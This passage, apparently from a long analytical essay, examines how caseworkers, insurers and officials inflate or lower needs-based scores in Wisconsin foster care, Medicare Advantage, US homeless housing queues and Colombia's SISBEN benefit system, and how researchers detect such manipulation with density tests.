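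Time pressure adds to this. Staff must complete an assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival in a home and again at least every six months. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Foster Care Rate* (2021), a guide to the state's computer system, explains that a rate lasts at most six months. When it ends, the basic payment continues but the supplement and any exceptional payment stop, so a late assessment can cost a family hundreds of dollars. Two data specialists told the researchers that caseworkers' annual performance reviews depend partly on submitting CANS on time, a target that a careless assessment can also meet.

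The computer calculates a monthly payment from the caseworker's ratings of the child. Saxena and colleagues found that if the foster parents think the payment is too low, caseworkers change the ratings until the amount is acceptable. The payment then determines what the record says about the child. One supervisor told Saxena and Guha that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child came to see that as their standard rate and demanded it for the next one. The supervisor also said that case managers came under pressure to score children higher.

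Foster parents can insist because good homes are scarce. A supervisor with 30 years' experience had seen foster parents give notice because they could no longer afford to support the child. The child then has to move, and repeated moves are associated with emotional and behavioural problems and make it harder for children to form lasting relationships. A caseworker who holds out for an accurate score risks a conflict with the family and possibly a worse outcome for the child, and can avoid both, at least for the next six months, by changing a few ratings.

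The agency trains and certifies everyone in scoring CANS, but ten interviewees said that new caseworkers learn from experienced staff, and from their own experience, how to handle the conflicts that the payment rule creates. This includes learning how to raise a payment without attracting attention. Most case managers leave within two years, so there are always newcomers to teach.

The payment rule also penalises good care. For example, a child might arrive with nightmares, violent outbursts and a habit of skipping school. The foster parents take the child to therapy, work with the school and sit up at night. Six months later all three ratings have fallen from 2 to 1, and at a hypothetical rate of $25 an item the family loses $75 a month. The child may well still need the therapy and the help at night, which are partly why the ratings improved. A supervisor in the study complained that some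 foster parents who got children into activities and a normal social life received half as much as others who made no effort.

Policymakers expected this fall in payments and saw it as a benefit, since better care would reduce children's needs and the cost of meeting them. Paying less makes sense if the payment covers only the present burden of care, but it gives foster parents no financial reason to reduce that burden and a reason to dispute any sign that it has shrunk. An honest caseworker has to tell the families who have reduced children's needs the most that they will earn less.

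### Why caseworkers do it

Saxena and Guha give three reasons for the manipulation: caseworkers want to keep children in stable homes, they think the basic rate is too low, and some foster parents take in several children, run their homes like a business and push for the highest payment they can get. In the first two cases the caseworker acts largely for the child's or family's benefit and in the third gives in to a demand, but the inflated record looks the same in all three.

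A fourth situation is harder to classify. One child in the study became severely depressed every year around the winter holidays, and one of the foster parents had to leave work to look after the child full time. CANS rates the past 30 days, so an assessment in early autumn would show the child doing well. A permanency consultant, whose job is to help find children a permanent home, said that staff edited the scores in anticipation of the depression. Such a rating is false about the past month but fairly accurate about what the family will soon face.

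In Wisconsin, caseworkers can apply for an exceptional payment to cover needs that the formula misses. *Wisconsin Uniform Foster Care Rates*, a public page from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, says that foster parents can ask for a new rate at any time. They must describe the child's needs, explain the request and propose an amount, and they can appeal the decision. A supervisor told Saxena and colleagues that nobody needed to manipulate CANS, because an exceptional payment could cover transport, therapy and school activities.

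But the supplement takes less work than an exceptional payment. Changing a rating takes seconds and needs no explanation, and the supplement's points transfer automatically from an approved CANS to the payment screen. For an exceptional payment, staff must select a category, enter an amount and, for some categories, write a justification, and a supervisor must approve it. The same supervisor said that overworked staff were unlikely to think of this until the day before the assessment was due.

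The statewide figures suggest this is only part of the answer. If 74% of payments in early 2017 included an exceptional amount, many Wisconsin caseworkers were managing the paperwork. The agency in the study may have used the official route less than others, or its caseworkers may have used both routes because even the two together left families short of money. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the many interviewees who said manipulation was the only convenient way to get families an adequate rate were probably overstating how hard the official route was.

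### What the inflated scores do to children and records

When a caseworker inflates a child's ratings, CANS recommends services to match, and 12 of the 20 interviewees said that children were being sent to services they didn't need. A case manager described a child in therapy who kept being asked "why are you so sad?" and answering "I'm not sad". Unneeded therapy costs money that the child welfare system is short of. Saxena and colleagues add that it may harm children, who are repeatedly told that something is wrong with them.

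The inflated ratings also make CANS unreliable as a record of progress. The state system keeps every assessment, and staff compare them to see whether a child's mental health is improving, which affects placement decisions. If the caseworker keeps the ratings high to protect a family's income, a child who is recovering appears to be stuck. A real decline is also harder to spot, because it looks like another negotiation over pay. The data specialists described several cases in which payments kept rising, the opposite of what the policy's designers had expected.

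Some of these records would be misleading even without gaming. A clinical therapist at the agency pointed out that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to deal with painful experiences. In those cases, a rise in the score may be a good sign.

The shortage of homes distorts the ratings in another direction. CANS might recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs, but such centres have few places. Saxena and Guha report that staff then alter the scores so that the recommendation matches an available placement, such as a group home that can't properly meet the child's needs. The altered scores hide the shortage, so anyone who uses them to estimate how many specialised places the state needs will get too low a number.

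Twelve interviewees still valued the first CANS assessment because it gave them a starting point for understanding a child's needs and choosing a suitable home. The tool's critics at the agency mostly objected to how it was used rather than to its questions. "CANS should not be tied to money," one permanency consultant said. The agency also scores its cases on seven domains of its own, without adding the scores into a total.

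### How strong the Wisconsin evidence is

The study explains well how the manipulation works, but it cannot show how much of it there is. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said that caseworkers inflate scores, which shows that staff knew the practice well but not what share of assessments were false. No independent assessor re-rated a sample of the children, so the average inflation could be one item per child or ten.

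Saxena and Guha also chose experienced staff to interview, and only two of the 20 were case managers. The others were eight supervisors, six permanency consultants including the head of their team, two data specialists, a programme director and a therapist. Most interviewees were therefore describing what other people did, though the supervisors would have seen many assessments. The researchers interviewed no foster parents, who might have described the same negotiations as attempts to correct careless assessments.

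The 2021 and 2023 papers apparently rest on the same 20 interviews, because the interviewees' roles and years of experience match almost exactly. The 2023 paper draws on 80 meetings, up from 55 in the 2021 paper. It adds detail to the earlier paper but doesn't independently confirm it. Some counts in the 2021 paper are inconsistent. For example, it reports 18 of 20 people as 80%, a small error that doesn't affect the main finding. The more serious limit is that all the evidence comes from one agency in one state.

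Wisconsin's payment rules would allow a better test. Level 1 foster parents receive no supplement, so their caseworkers have no reason to inflate a child's score to raise the payment. If scores for similar children rose faster in level 2 homes than in level 1 homes, pay would be a likely cause. The comparison would need care because level 1 homes belong mostly to relatives, and children living with relatives may recover at a different pace. Researchers could also ask teachers to rate the school items separately and see whether the gap between teachers' and caseworkers' ratings widens when the score affects payment.

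Interests other than foster parents' pay also affect CANS ratings. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which therapists recorded more mental health needs than caseworkers did. Therapists are trained to notice more, but they also earn money by treating the needs they find. Caseworkers have to find a provider and arrange appointments for each need they record. A Wisconsin caseworker therefore has reasons to score too high and reasons to score too low, which is another reason not to guess the size of the inflation from the strength of the complaints.

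### Interpreting policy or gaming it

The agency's programme director rejected the word "gaming". The director said that CANS is "basically policy" and that all government policy contains contradictions that frontline staff have to resolve. "We interpret it and bend it however necessary to make it work", the director said, and if that counted as gaming, "that would mean we are gaming all policy". Eight of the 20 interviewees did not regard the resulting decisions as unethical or unsound, and some saw them as the way the system was set up to work.

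The argument has some force, because Wisconsin asks caseworkers to keep placements stable, rate children accurately and use a payment rule that penalises families when children improve, and they often cannot do all three. Frontline staff in every public service must use judgement where rules conflict. A caseworker who raises the rating of the child with seasonal depression serves the purpose of the supplement better than one who applies the 30-day rule strictly.

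But a caseworker who applies for an exceptional payment states a reason, which a supervisor can reject, a colleague can question and an auditor can find years later. A false rating of 3 for anger control doesn't record the real reason for it, so nobody can review how the official used the discretion the director describes. The false rating also counts as gaming in the sense used earlier, whatever the motive.

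The benefits and harms fall on different people. Foster parents gain income, the caseworker avoids a dispute, and the child may gain a stable home, which could outweigh everything else in a particular case. Counties bear much of the cost, because they pay foster families partly out of the funds that support other child welfare services. Foster parents who don't know they can push for more are paid less to look after an equally troubled child. Children who go to unnecessary therapy are also harmed, though the change was supposed to help them.

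Inflated scores also make it harder to argue for raising the basic rate if it is too low. Legislators need to see that families with ordinary children cannot manage on it. When caseworkers make up the difference by recording ordinary children as troubled, Wisconsin appears to have unusually needy foster children and an adequate payment scheme. In 2017 the Legislative Fiscal Bureau saw the high number of extra payments as a possible sign that the basic rate was too low, but it could not tell from those figures how many of the payments reflected real needs.

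Caseworkers' good intentions therefore justify less than the director suggests. They are a strong reason to raise the basic rate, to stop cutting the payment as soon as a child improves and to make exceptional payments simpler to get, but a much weaker reason to hide these problems in the children's records.

### California's tiers

California plans to pay foster families based on CANS from July 2027, under its Tiered Rate Structure. The payment will depend on the child's needs rather than the type of home. California will sort children into statistical classes, which are groups of children with similar patterns of ratings, whereas Wisconsin multiplies a count of high ratings by a fixed sum. A child's class will determine the tier, and families will receive more money for each higher tier.

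In Wisconsin, an item that counts towards pay adds the same amount for every child, so an assessor who wants to raise a payment can work out the effect of changing it. With classes, the effect of one rating depends on all the others, and the assessor could not easily predict it by hand. A rating of 3 for running away might move a child with a history of violence and self-harm into a higher class but make no difference to a child whose other ratings are low.

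This protection may not last, because caseworkers could learn how to reach a higher tier without understanding the statistics. They could enter different ratings and see which tier comes out, or remember which kinds of children ended up in the top tier. Tiers also replace many small payment steps with a few large ones. A false rating on one item will usually earn nothing, but for a child near a boundary it could earn the whole difference between two tiers. Score inflation may therefore become less common but more expensive where it occurs.

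A class is also harder to explain than a sum. A foster parent in Wisconsin can see which items counted and argue about them, while one in California may learn only that a child's ratings resemble those of other children in the same tier. The California method makes bargaining harder, but it also makes real mistakes harder to correct.

California has set aside money for scoring fidelity, meaning that assessors follow the manual and would give the same child the same ratings. This can reduce honest inconsistency, which matters when a single rating may change a tier. The caseworkers in Wisconsin had also passed their CANS certification, so fidelity work will do less about deliberate inflation unless someone outside the negotiation re-rates a sample of children.

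### Medicare and the size of the effect

Neither state provides a measurement of how much payment inflates a score, and the best evidence comes from Medicare. Most Medicare members are older Americans. They can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private plan a monthly amount for each member, with more for those likely to need more care, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people.

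The adjustment uses a composite risk score that adds up weights for the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Suppose the base payment is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis of heart failure adds 0.3 to the score. Recording it earns the plan another $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. The plan must record the diagnosis again each year to keep the extra payment, much as a Wisconsin caseworker must rate a child again every six months. In traditional Medicare, most payments to doctors don't depend on the diagnosis, so doctors have less reason to record every condition.

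Upcoding means recording people as sicker than a neutral assessor would. Comparing the average scores of people in private plans and people in traditional Medicare would not reveal it, because those who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker to begin with. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. That average does not change when people switch between the two kinds of cover unless their recorded health also changes, so if private plans record more illness for the same people, it rises as more people join them.

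In a hypothetical county, residents would average a score of 1.0 if all were in traditional Medicare, and private plans add 0.1 to each member's score. If 20% of residents belong to private plans, the county's average is 1.02, and if 40% do, it is 1.04. Dividing the change in the average, 0.02, by the change in the share, 0.2, gives the 0.1 that the plans add. The result is the same whether the people who switched were healthy or ill. The method assumes that people's real health did not get worse in the same counties and years in which private plans grew fastest.

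Geruso and Layton estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. They also found more intensive coding where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. This fits the idea that an insurer gains from a higher score but needs a doctor to record the diagnosis, just as a Wisconsin foster parent needs a caseworker.

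Some of the extra diagnoses are surely correct, but even these can cause overpayment. Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis from the costs of patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors tend to record a condition when it needs attention. If a private plan also records mild cases, it is paid the typical traditional rate for patients who cost much less. The 6% to 16% therefore measures how much payment changes what plans record, and the share of diagnoses that are false could be much smaller.

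The Medicare percentage doesn't carry over to foster care. Insurers employ specialists and use software to find diagnoses that increase payments, while foster parents can only try to persuade the raters. But a rating for anger control is easier to manipulate than a diagnosis of heart failure, which someone could check against a scan. The Medicare result does show that payment can shift a composite score substantially across millions of people, even in a system with audits and legal penalties for fraud.

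An October 2024 report by the inspector general of the US health department examined health risk assessments, which are check-ups, often in the member's home, that insurers offer and sometimes carry out through hired companies. It estimated that private plans received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in these assessments and linked chart reviews, with no other record of care for the condition in the previous year. Twenty companies received about 80% of the money.

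A diagnosis with no record of care has two main explanations. Either the patient did not have the condition and Medicare paid for nothing, or the patient had a serious illness that nobody treated. Basing a payment on a recorded need therefore does not ensure that anybody meets the need. In Wisconsin, children went to therapy they didn't need because their scores were inflated, whereas Medicare paid plans to care for illnesses with no record of care.

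In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that differences in coding made the risk scores of private plans' members about 16% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government cuts every plan's scores by 5.9% to allow for this, but the remaining gap of about 10% cost around $40 billion in 2025. Because the cut is the same for every plan, it takes too little from insurers that code most aggressively and too much from any that code no more than traditional Medicare does, including any that stop upcoding.

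Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare also phased in a new version of the formula that dropped more than 2,000 diagnosis codes. The new version gives diabetes the same weight whether or not the record lists complications, so a plan no longer earns more by recording a member's diabetes as more severe. This makes payments less accurate, because diabetes with complications is more expensive to treat, and a plan with many such patients now has to cover the difference from other payments.

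## Scores that decide who is housed first

A false point in a housing queue takes a place from another applicant, because the number of homes doesn't change with the scores. In Wisconsin or Medicare, whoever funds the payment bears the cost.

Suppose five homeless people are waiting for two free flats, and those with the highest scores are housed first. The scale runs from 0 to 17, and a different assessor scores each person.

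| Client | Honest score | Carla's assessor adds 2 | All assessors add 6 | All except Ben's add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Ben | 12 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Carla | 11 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Dev | 9 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Ed | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Ana and Ben are housed if all the scores are honest, but two false points on Carla's score give her Ben's flat. Once Ben's assessor learns why he lost it, they have a reason to inflate the next client's score, if only to get that client the place they would have had under honest scoring.

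If every assessor adds six points, Ana, Ben and Carla all reach the scale's maximum of 17, and someone has to choose two of the three by other means. Without that maximum, the order would not change. If only Ben's assessor stays honest, Ben drops from second to joint last. Honest assessors do more harm to their own clients as score inflation becomes more common.

A foster care caseworker can stop raising ratings once the payment satisfies the family, but a housing assessor rarely knows the other applicants' scores, so the safest score to give is the highest one. The temptation to inflate scores also grows as housing becomes scarcer. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) reports that Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied.

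### The VI-SPDAT

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the local bodies that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way. They must also give priority to those in greatest need. One aim was to make help easier to find. In King County, which includes Seattle, people used to telephone housing providers one by one. When officials there compared providers' rules on criminal records, they found 80 versions, according to *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* (Brown, Fyall and colleagues, 2021).

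The department did not prescribe a questionnaire, and many communities chose the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). It was free online, and communities in at least 39 states were using it by 2015, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022).

In 2013 the non-profit Community Solutions and the firm OrgCode Consulting created the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) by merging the Vulnerability Index with OrgCode's longer assessment, the SPDAT. The Vulnerability Index was a list of risk factors for early death among homeless people that drew on research in Boston. *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes 34 questions, mostly answered yes or no, in four groups: history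 of housing and homelessness, risks, social life and daily functioning, and health.

Clients earn points by reporting problems. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces several of the rules. A person gets one point for usually sleeping anywhere other than a shelter or similar programme, and another for being unable to manage basic needs such as washing and getting food. Skipping, misusing or selling prescribed medicine also earns a point. Each point is based on one to six questions, and a yes to any of them is often enough to earn it. Someone with one problem in a group of questions may therefore score the same as someone with several.

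A total of 0 to 3 pointed to no housing help, 4 to 7 to rapid rehousing (temporary help with rent), and 8 or more to permanent supportive housing (a subsidised home with support services and no time limit). OrgCode intended the total only to show who needed a fuller assessment, but many communities used it to rank people. But Petry and colleagues cite a study in Travis County, Texas, that found no association between scores and who was selected for housing.

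### Coaching, repeat assessments and silence

Brown and colleagues interviewed 18 recently housed tenants, 27 staff and 11 policy leaders in King County in 2019. The county had at first filled vacancies directly from the top of a list sorted by score. So many people scored near the maximum that staff began drawing up a weekly priority group of 40 to 50 people, initially those who scored 16 or 17.

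One tenant said an assessor had explained that a score of 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing and a lower score did not. The tenant admitted that this affected their answers, saying, "I'm trying to get my high score". Staff and tenants said that other assessors also coached clients, and that some assessed a client repeatedly until the score was high enough. A couple of tenants believed that case managers had altered their scores to help them.

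Repeat assessments also have innocent causes. Clients forget that they have already answered the questions, several agencies assess the same person, and needs change. King County encouraged staff to update records when a client's situation got worse. But repetition can raise a score even if everyone is honest. If a client's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of four assessments will average about two points above the true score, an advantage that clients assessed only once don't get.

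Rewording is just as hard to classify. Some assessors rephrased questions so that clients could understand them, which should make the answers more accurate. Telling clients that a high score matters might lead some to admit a drug problem and others to invent one.

Many clients understated their problems. One tenant, who had learned over a lifetime not to discuss problems, denied having any at the first assessment. Staff thought that undocumented immigrants held back because they feared deportation. One policy leader pointed out that assessors were asking about drug use in a sober shelter, where residents could hardly admit to it. A 70-year-old veteran with an amputated limb and a substance use disorder kept scoring 9.

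An assessor in Minnesota, whom Wilkey and colleagues quote from an earlier study, recalled that staff used to tell clients "not to have any problems" if they wanted a place in a programme. Clients who still hid their problems under the new rules lost points.

King County officially allowed assessors to flag a score that looked wrong and recommend a change, but staff said that clients with flagged scores still did not get priority. An assessor who knew that a client was sicker than the answers suggested therefore had a reason to coach the client, with much the same motives as the Wisconsin caseworkers.

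The King County evidence shows that coaching happened but not how often. The tenant's account is first-hand, but much of what staff reported was about other people's conduct. Several tenants said they knew high scores helped but had not exaggerated. All 18 tenants had obtained housing, so the study includes nobody who lost a place to someone with an inflated score.

Evidence from Los Angeles is weaker still. Three of the 13 policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed suspected that scores were inflated, and one spoke of "fluffed up" answers. For *Playing God* (2025), Koumoundouros, Petry and colleagues interviewed 20 staff in 2021 who decided when and whom to assess and whether to tell clients their scores. These staff could therefore have gamed the score, but the published summary doesn't report that anyone did.

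### What the score measured

If the total measured need well, two assessors who saw the same person within a short time would give similar scores. Petry and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Brown tested this with 1,495 single adults in one Midwestern community. Among people assessed more than once, scores agreed poorly over time and between assessors. Brown suggested three possible causes: poor training, clients giving answers they thought would look acceptable, and staff misreporting to get clients housed. The records were not enough to separate these causes, so the poor agreement does not prove gaming.

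A later study used Utah's records from August 2014 to October 2022, including 7,169 people who took the VI-SPDAT. According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), scores agreed better when the same provider repeated the assessment than when a different one did. Agreement also fell as more time passed between assessments, most steeply when six months to a year had passed. Some of that fall must reflect real changes in people's lives. The difference between providers is more troubling, because it means a client's place in the queue depends partly on who asked the questions.

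The Utah researchers also found that the VI-SPDAT's questions did not consistently measure the same thing, while those of the longer SPDAT did so acceptably or well. This matters more if a community treats the total as a measure of a single quantity, vulnerability, than if the questionnaire is a checklist of separate dangers, such as frostbite and debt, which need not occur together.

Wilkey and colleagues compared white people and people of colour in the counties around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia. Among single adults, the odds of scoring 8 or more were about 24% lower for people of colour. The study's figure of 32% comes from inverting the odds ratio. Average scores differed only slightly. Among families, the odds of a high score were similar overall. White single adults were more likely to earn a point in eight of the 16 scored categories, and single adults of colour in three.

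This gap alone does not prove bias, because the groups might differ in need. Testing for bias requires a measure of need from outside the questionnaire. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), a three-year project by researchers in Los Angeles, used county records of jail stays, hospital admissions, psychiatric holds and deaths. The VI-SPDAT was not much better than random guessing at predicting these events. Black and Latinx clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to experience one. County records have their own flaws, since a jail stay depends partly on whom the police arrest, but they show that the racial gap was not simply a difference in need.

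Petry and colleagues found the score more useful. Using data from OrgCode, they followed 11,036 people in 16 communities who had been living on the streets or in similar places and left homelessness between 2015 and 2017. Within a year, 32.9% of those who had scored 8 or more were homeless again, compared with 15.1% of those who had scored 4 to 7. Each extra point was associated with 19% higher odds of return, after adjusting for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year of assessment.

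High scorers also did better in permanent supportive housing, where 28.9% became homeless again, than in rapid rehousing, where 56.2% did. The rate in rapid rehousing was about twice as high for all high scorers together, and roughly three times as high when people with the same score of 8, 9 or 10 are compared. The paper's summary gives the threefold figure. The housing was not assigned at random, so the people in each programme may have differed in ways that the score missed.

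These results are compatible with the poor predictions in Los Angeles, because a person can keep a flat and still end up in hospital. They also suggest that the score still carried some information in 2017, despite inflation. In rapid rehousing, however, 14.4% of people who scored 7 became homeless again, compared with 48.8% of those who scored 8. Need is unlikely to rise so sharply over one point. Staff may have raised the scores of clients they knew to be in serious trouble to the threshold of 8, which would have made an 8 more informative than a score based on honest answers alone. Faulty data could also explain the jump. Checking for bunching at 8 would require the scores of everyone assessed, but this sample covers only people who had left homelessness.

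### What replaced the ranking

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT and advised communities to find something better. According to Moses and Oliva, OrgCode complained that communities relied on the score alone, when it should have been one part of a decision, and that some used the free questionnaire without proper training. The CESTTRR team adds that OrgCode was concerned about racial equity, but neither account mentions gaming.

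The CESTTRR team wrote a 19-question replacement for Los Angeles. The team chose and weighted the questions by how well answers to the old questions had predicted jail, hospitalization, psychiatric holds and death. People who had been homeless helped reword them. In the team's tests, a measure of accuracy rose by 11%, and racial bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latinx clients. Assessors are supposed to ask the questions in private, and never at a first meeting.

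In a pilot, 18 case managers and 49 clients responded well to the new version, but the pilot did not test whether it resists coaching. The weights come from answers to the old wording, so the predictions may change if clients become more open, as the team expects, or learn which answers count.

The CESTTRR team recommended giving priority to people with higher scores but advised against setting a minimum score for eligibility. Groups can have different average scores even on an unbiased questionnaire, so a minimum could exclude more of one group. By contrast, Johnston and colleagues report that the Los Angeles homeless services authority now treats the score as a condition of eligibility and no longer ranks people by it.

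This change removes much of the reward for inflating scores. If 11 points were enough to qualify in the invented list, Ana, Ben and Carla would all qualify and would gain nothing from extra points. Dev, who has 9, would still benefit from two false points. The authority would also need another way to choose among the other three.

In King County, staff from different agencies met at a weekly case conference to nominate people from the priority group for vacant homes. Scores on a second, more narrative assessment broke ties. Staff believed this matched people to suitable homes better than the ranking had. Making a false claim is also riskier in front of colleagues who may know the client.

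But the conferences favored clients whose advocates were persuasive. Clients could not attend, and about ten of the roughly 90 people invited came regularly, so a client with a busy case manager might have no advocate. Newer staff and those who spoke English as a second language found it harder to argue a case. Staff complained of having to "duke it out" over whose client had suffered more, and one policy leader called the meetings "super demeaning". King County stopped relying on the VI-SPDAT to set priorities in October 2020 and removed it altogether in March 2022.

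Other communities, including Santa Clara County in California and the Canadian city of Hamilton, were still using the questionnaire in 2024. The NLIHC summary of June 2025 describes it as the usual first screening in many places.

In July 2024, Los Angeles moved supportive housing matching from its eight regions to a central office. Johnston and colleagues also asked the 13 policymakers about an algorithm that would assign each client to one of three queues: services only, rapid rehousing or permanent supportive housing. Homes would go to clients in order of arrival. Most of the policymakers were open to using the algorithm alongside human decision-makers. Clients would no longer compete for rank within a queue, but their answers would still help decide which queue they joined. The algorithm would also be trained on past records that several of the policymakers did not trust.

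### The case for a score

Moses and Oliva defend the VI-SPDAT by comparing it with the complete discretion caseworkers had before, when a person's chance of a home could depend largely on which caseworker they got and nobody checked for prejudice. Some King County staff agreed, saying that the standard assessment helped clients whose case managers were new or lacked connections. Policy leaders valued the pressure on providers to accept people with the greatest needs instead of the easiest tenants.

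Coaching made housing depend partly on luck again, since it helped to have an assessor who explained the scoring. But a common questionnaire leaves a record that others can examine. Researchers could measure the racial gap only because communities had asked everyone much the same questions, and no comparable record exists of the earlier calls and favours. Some discretion also remains. One Los Angeles policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician called about a particular client, staff had to act regardless of the score.

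A Chicago study that Brown and colleagues cite comes closer to a direct comparison because it looked at supportive housing before and after the city introduced its coordinated system. The proportion of residents with mental illness, substance use disorders or both did not change, but residents became more likely to get housing with intensive support. Black clients were less likely than others to get this housing, even after the researchers accounted for mental health and substance use. Chicago's new system seems to have improved the kind of help people received more than the choice of who received it.

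No scoring method removes the shortage that makes a false point valuable. King County's policy leaders said that the separate systems for families, young people and veterans worked better because the gap between need and supply was much smaller for those groups. Brown and colleagues suggest that the money spent on running the system for single adults might have achieved as much if spent on homes. In the invented list, a third flat would have housed Carla without any false points, although Dev's assessor would then have had a reason to add some.

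## Scores with a cut-off: eligibility for poverty benefits

Homeless applicants compete for a place in a queue, but a family applying for a poverty benefit usually only has to meet a fixed cut-off. A family that qualifies with a false score uses up money that the programme could spend on someone else, but it does not push a particular applicant down a list.

Rich countries can often check an applicant's income against government records. Poorer countries commonly use a proxy means test instead, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the type of floor and toilet and years of schooling. The formula combines these into a composite score, and a cut-off determines who is eligible.

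Suppose a formula gives better-off families higher scores, and families scoring 47 or below qualify for a benefit. One family gets 8 points for a cement floor, 14 for a flush toilet, 9 for piped water, 8 for the number of rooms and 10 for the mother's five years of schooling, at two points a year, for a total of 49. If the interviewer records four years of schooling instead, the total falls to 47 and the family qualifies. A family at 70 would need false answers to most of the questions, while a family at 40 already qualifies. Gaming should therefore concentrate on families a little above the line, as in the earlier example of the assessor.

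### Colombia's SISBEN

In the mid-1990s Colombia began scoring households with a proxy means test called SISBEN. It scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its utilities, housing, education and demographics, including income per person. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 scores also determined access to housing improvements, food for elderly people and educational subsidies.

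The national government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the score. Municipalities decided when to send interviewers door to door, and their own staff entered the answers.

The main study of what happened next is Camacho and Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2011. The two economists used the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003 in the poorer urban neighbourhoods of 785 municipalities. Because the records contain the answers as well as the scores, they could recalculate each score and look for patterns that honest interviews would not produce.

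In the first of two stages of manipulation, which lasted until 1997, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before that year's election. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify them, so a mayor could win goodwill by sending out interviewers. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later. Camacho and Conover call this behaviour strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since a family interviewed in an election year might get an accurate score.

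Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it. This gap grew until 2003, while the surges in interviews before elections disappeared.

The release of the formula is close to a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one condition and lets them compare before and after. The cut-off stayed the same, but officials could now work out which answers would bring a family under it. However, the planning department released the formula to the whole country at about the same time, so there are no municipalities without it to compare against. Families were also learning in those years that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave politicians a new reason to lower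 scores. The timing makes the release a very likely cause of the break, but does not show how much of the break would have appeared anyway as voters learned that scores mattered.

### Finding manipulation in a histogram

Researchers detect this kind of gaming by counting how many households fall in each narrow band of scores. Incomes, houses and schooling vary gradually across a population, so the counts should too. The table shows a break in this pattern in an invented town where families scoring 47 or below qualify. Each block in the last column stands for about 20 families.

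| Score | Families expected from a smooth curve | Families recorded | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–43 | 196 | 196 | ██████████ |
| 44–45 | 200 | 220 | ███████████ |
| 46–47 | 202 | 282 | ██████████████ |
| 48–49 | 202 | 122 | ██████ |
| 50–51 | 200 | 180 | █████████ |
| 52–53 | 196 | 196 | ██████████ |

The two bands just below the line hold 100 more families than expected, and the two just above it hold 100 fewer. The simplest explanation is that someone moved 100 families from above the line to below it.

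Nobody knows the smooth curve, so researchers must estimate it. One method fits a curve through the bands far from the cut-off, extends it across the gap and counts the excess. Another, called a density test, estimates the height of the curve at the cut-off twice, once from the scores below and once from those above, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. In the invented town, 404 families scored between 46 and 49. If each were equally likely to be in either band, the lower one would hold about 202, give or take 10, so 282 is far more than chance would plausibly produce. In a village with only 20 families between 46 and 49, the same proportions would give 14 and 6, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in nine.

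A break could also have an innocent cause, and Camacho and Conover checked several. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula itself did not produce the break. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, but a recession should move the whole curve towards lower scores without breaking it at one point. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had much less to gain from a low score, and all three curves were smooth at 47. The municipalities had not switched to interviewing mostly poor neighbourhoods either.

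A density test cannot detect manipulation that shifts every score equally. If the interviewers in the invented town had taken six points off every family's score, the whole histogram would have moved six points to the left without a break. The 598 families whose true scores were between 48 and 53 would all have qualified, about six times as many as in the table. Only an outside measure could reveal the shift. Colombia's 1997 scores had no break at 47, but they were already lower than the household survey implied. Municipalities may have interviewed their poorest residents that year, or interviewers may have been scoring everyone generously.

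A density test at the cut-off can also miss manipulation that moves scores far below it. In one Colombian municipality, records for a single day cover about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods who all scored exactly 31. Their records list the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. The resulting spike is 16 points below the cut-off. The test would also miss an official who lowered the scores of supporters and raised those of an equal number of opponents, because the counts on each side of the cut-off would stay the same.

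Bunching also makes it harder to find out whether a benefit works. Researchers often compare people just below a cut-off with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. If officials or applicants choose who ends up below, the groups may differ in political connections or determination, and researchers can credit the benefit with effects it did not have.

### Who lowered the scores in Colombia

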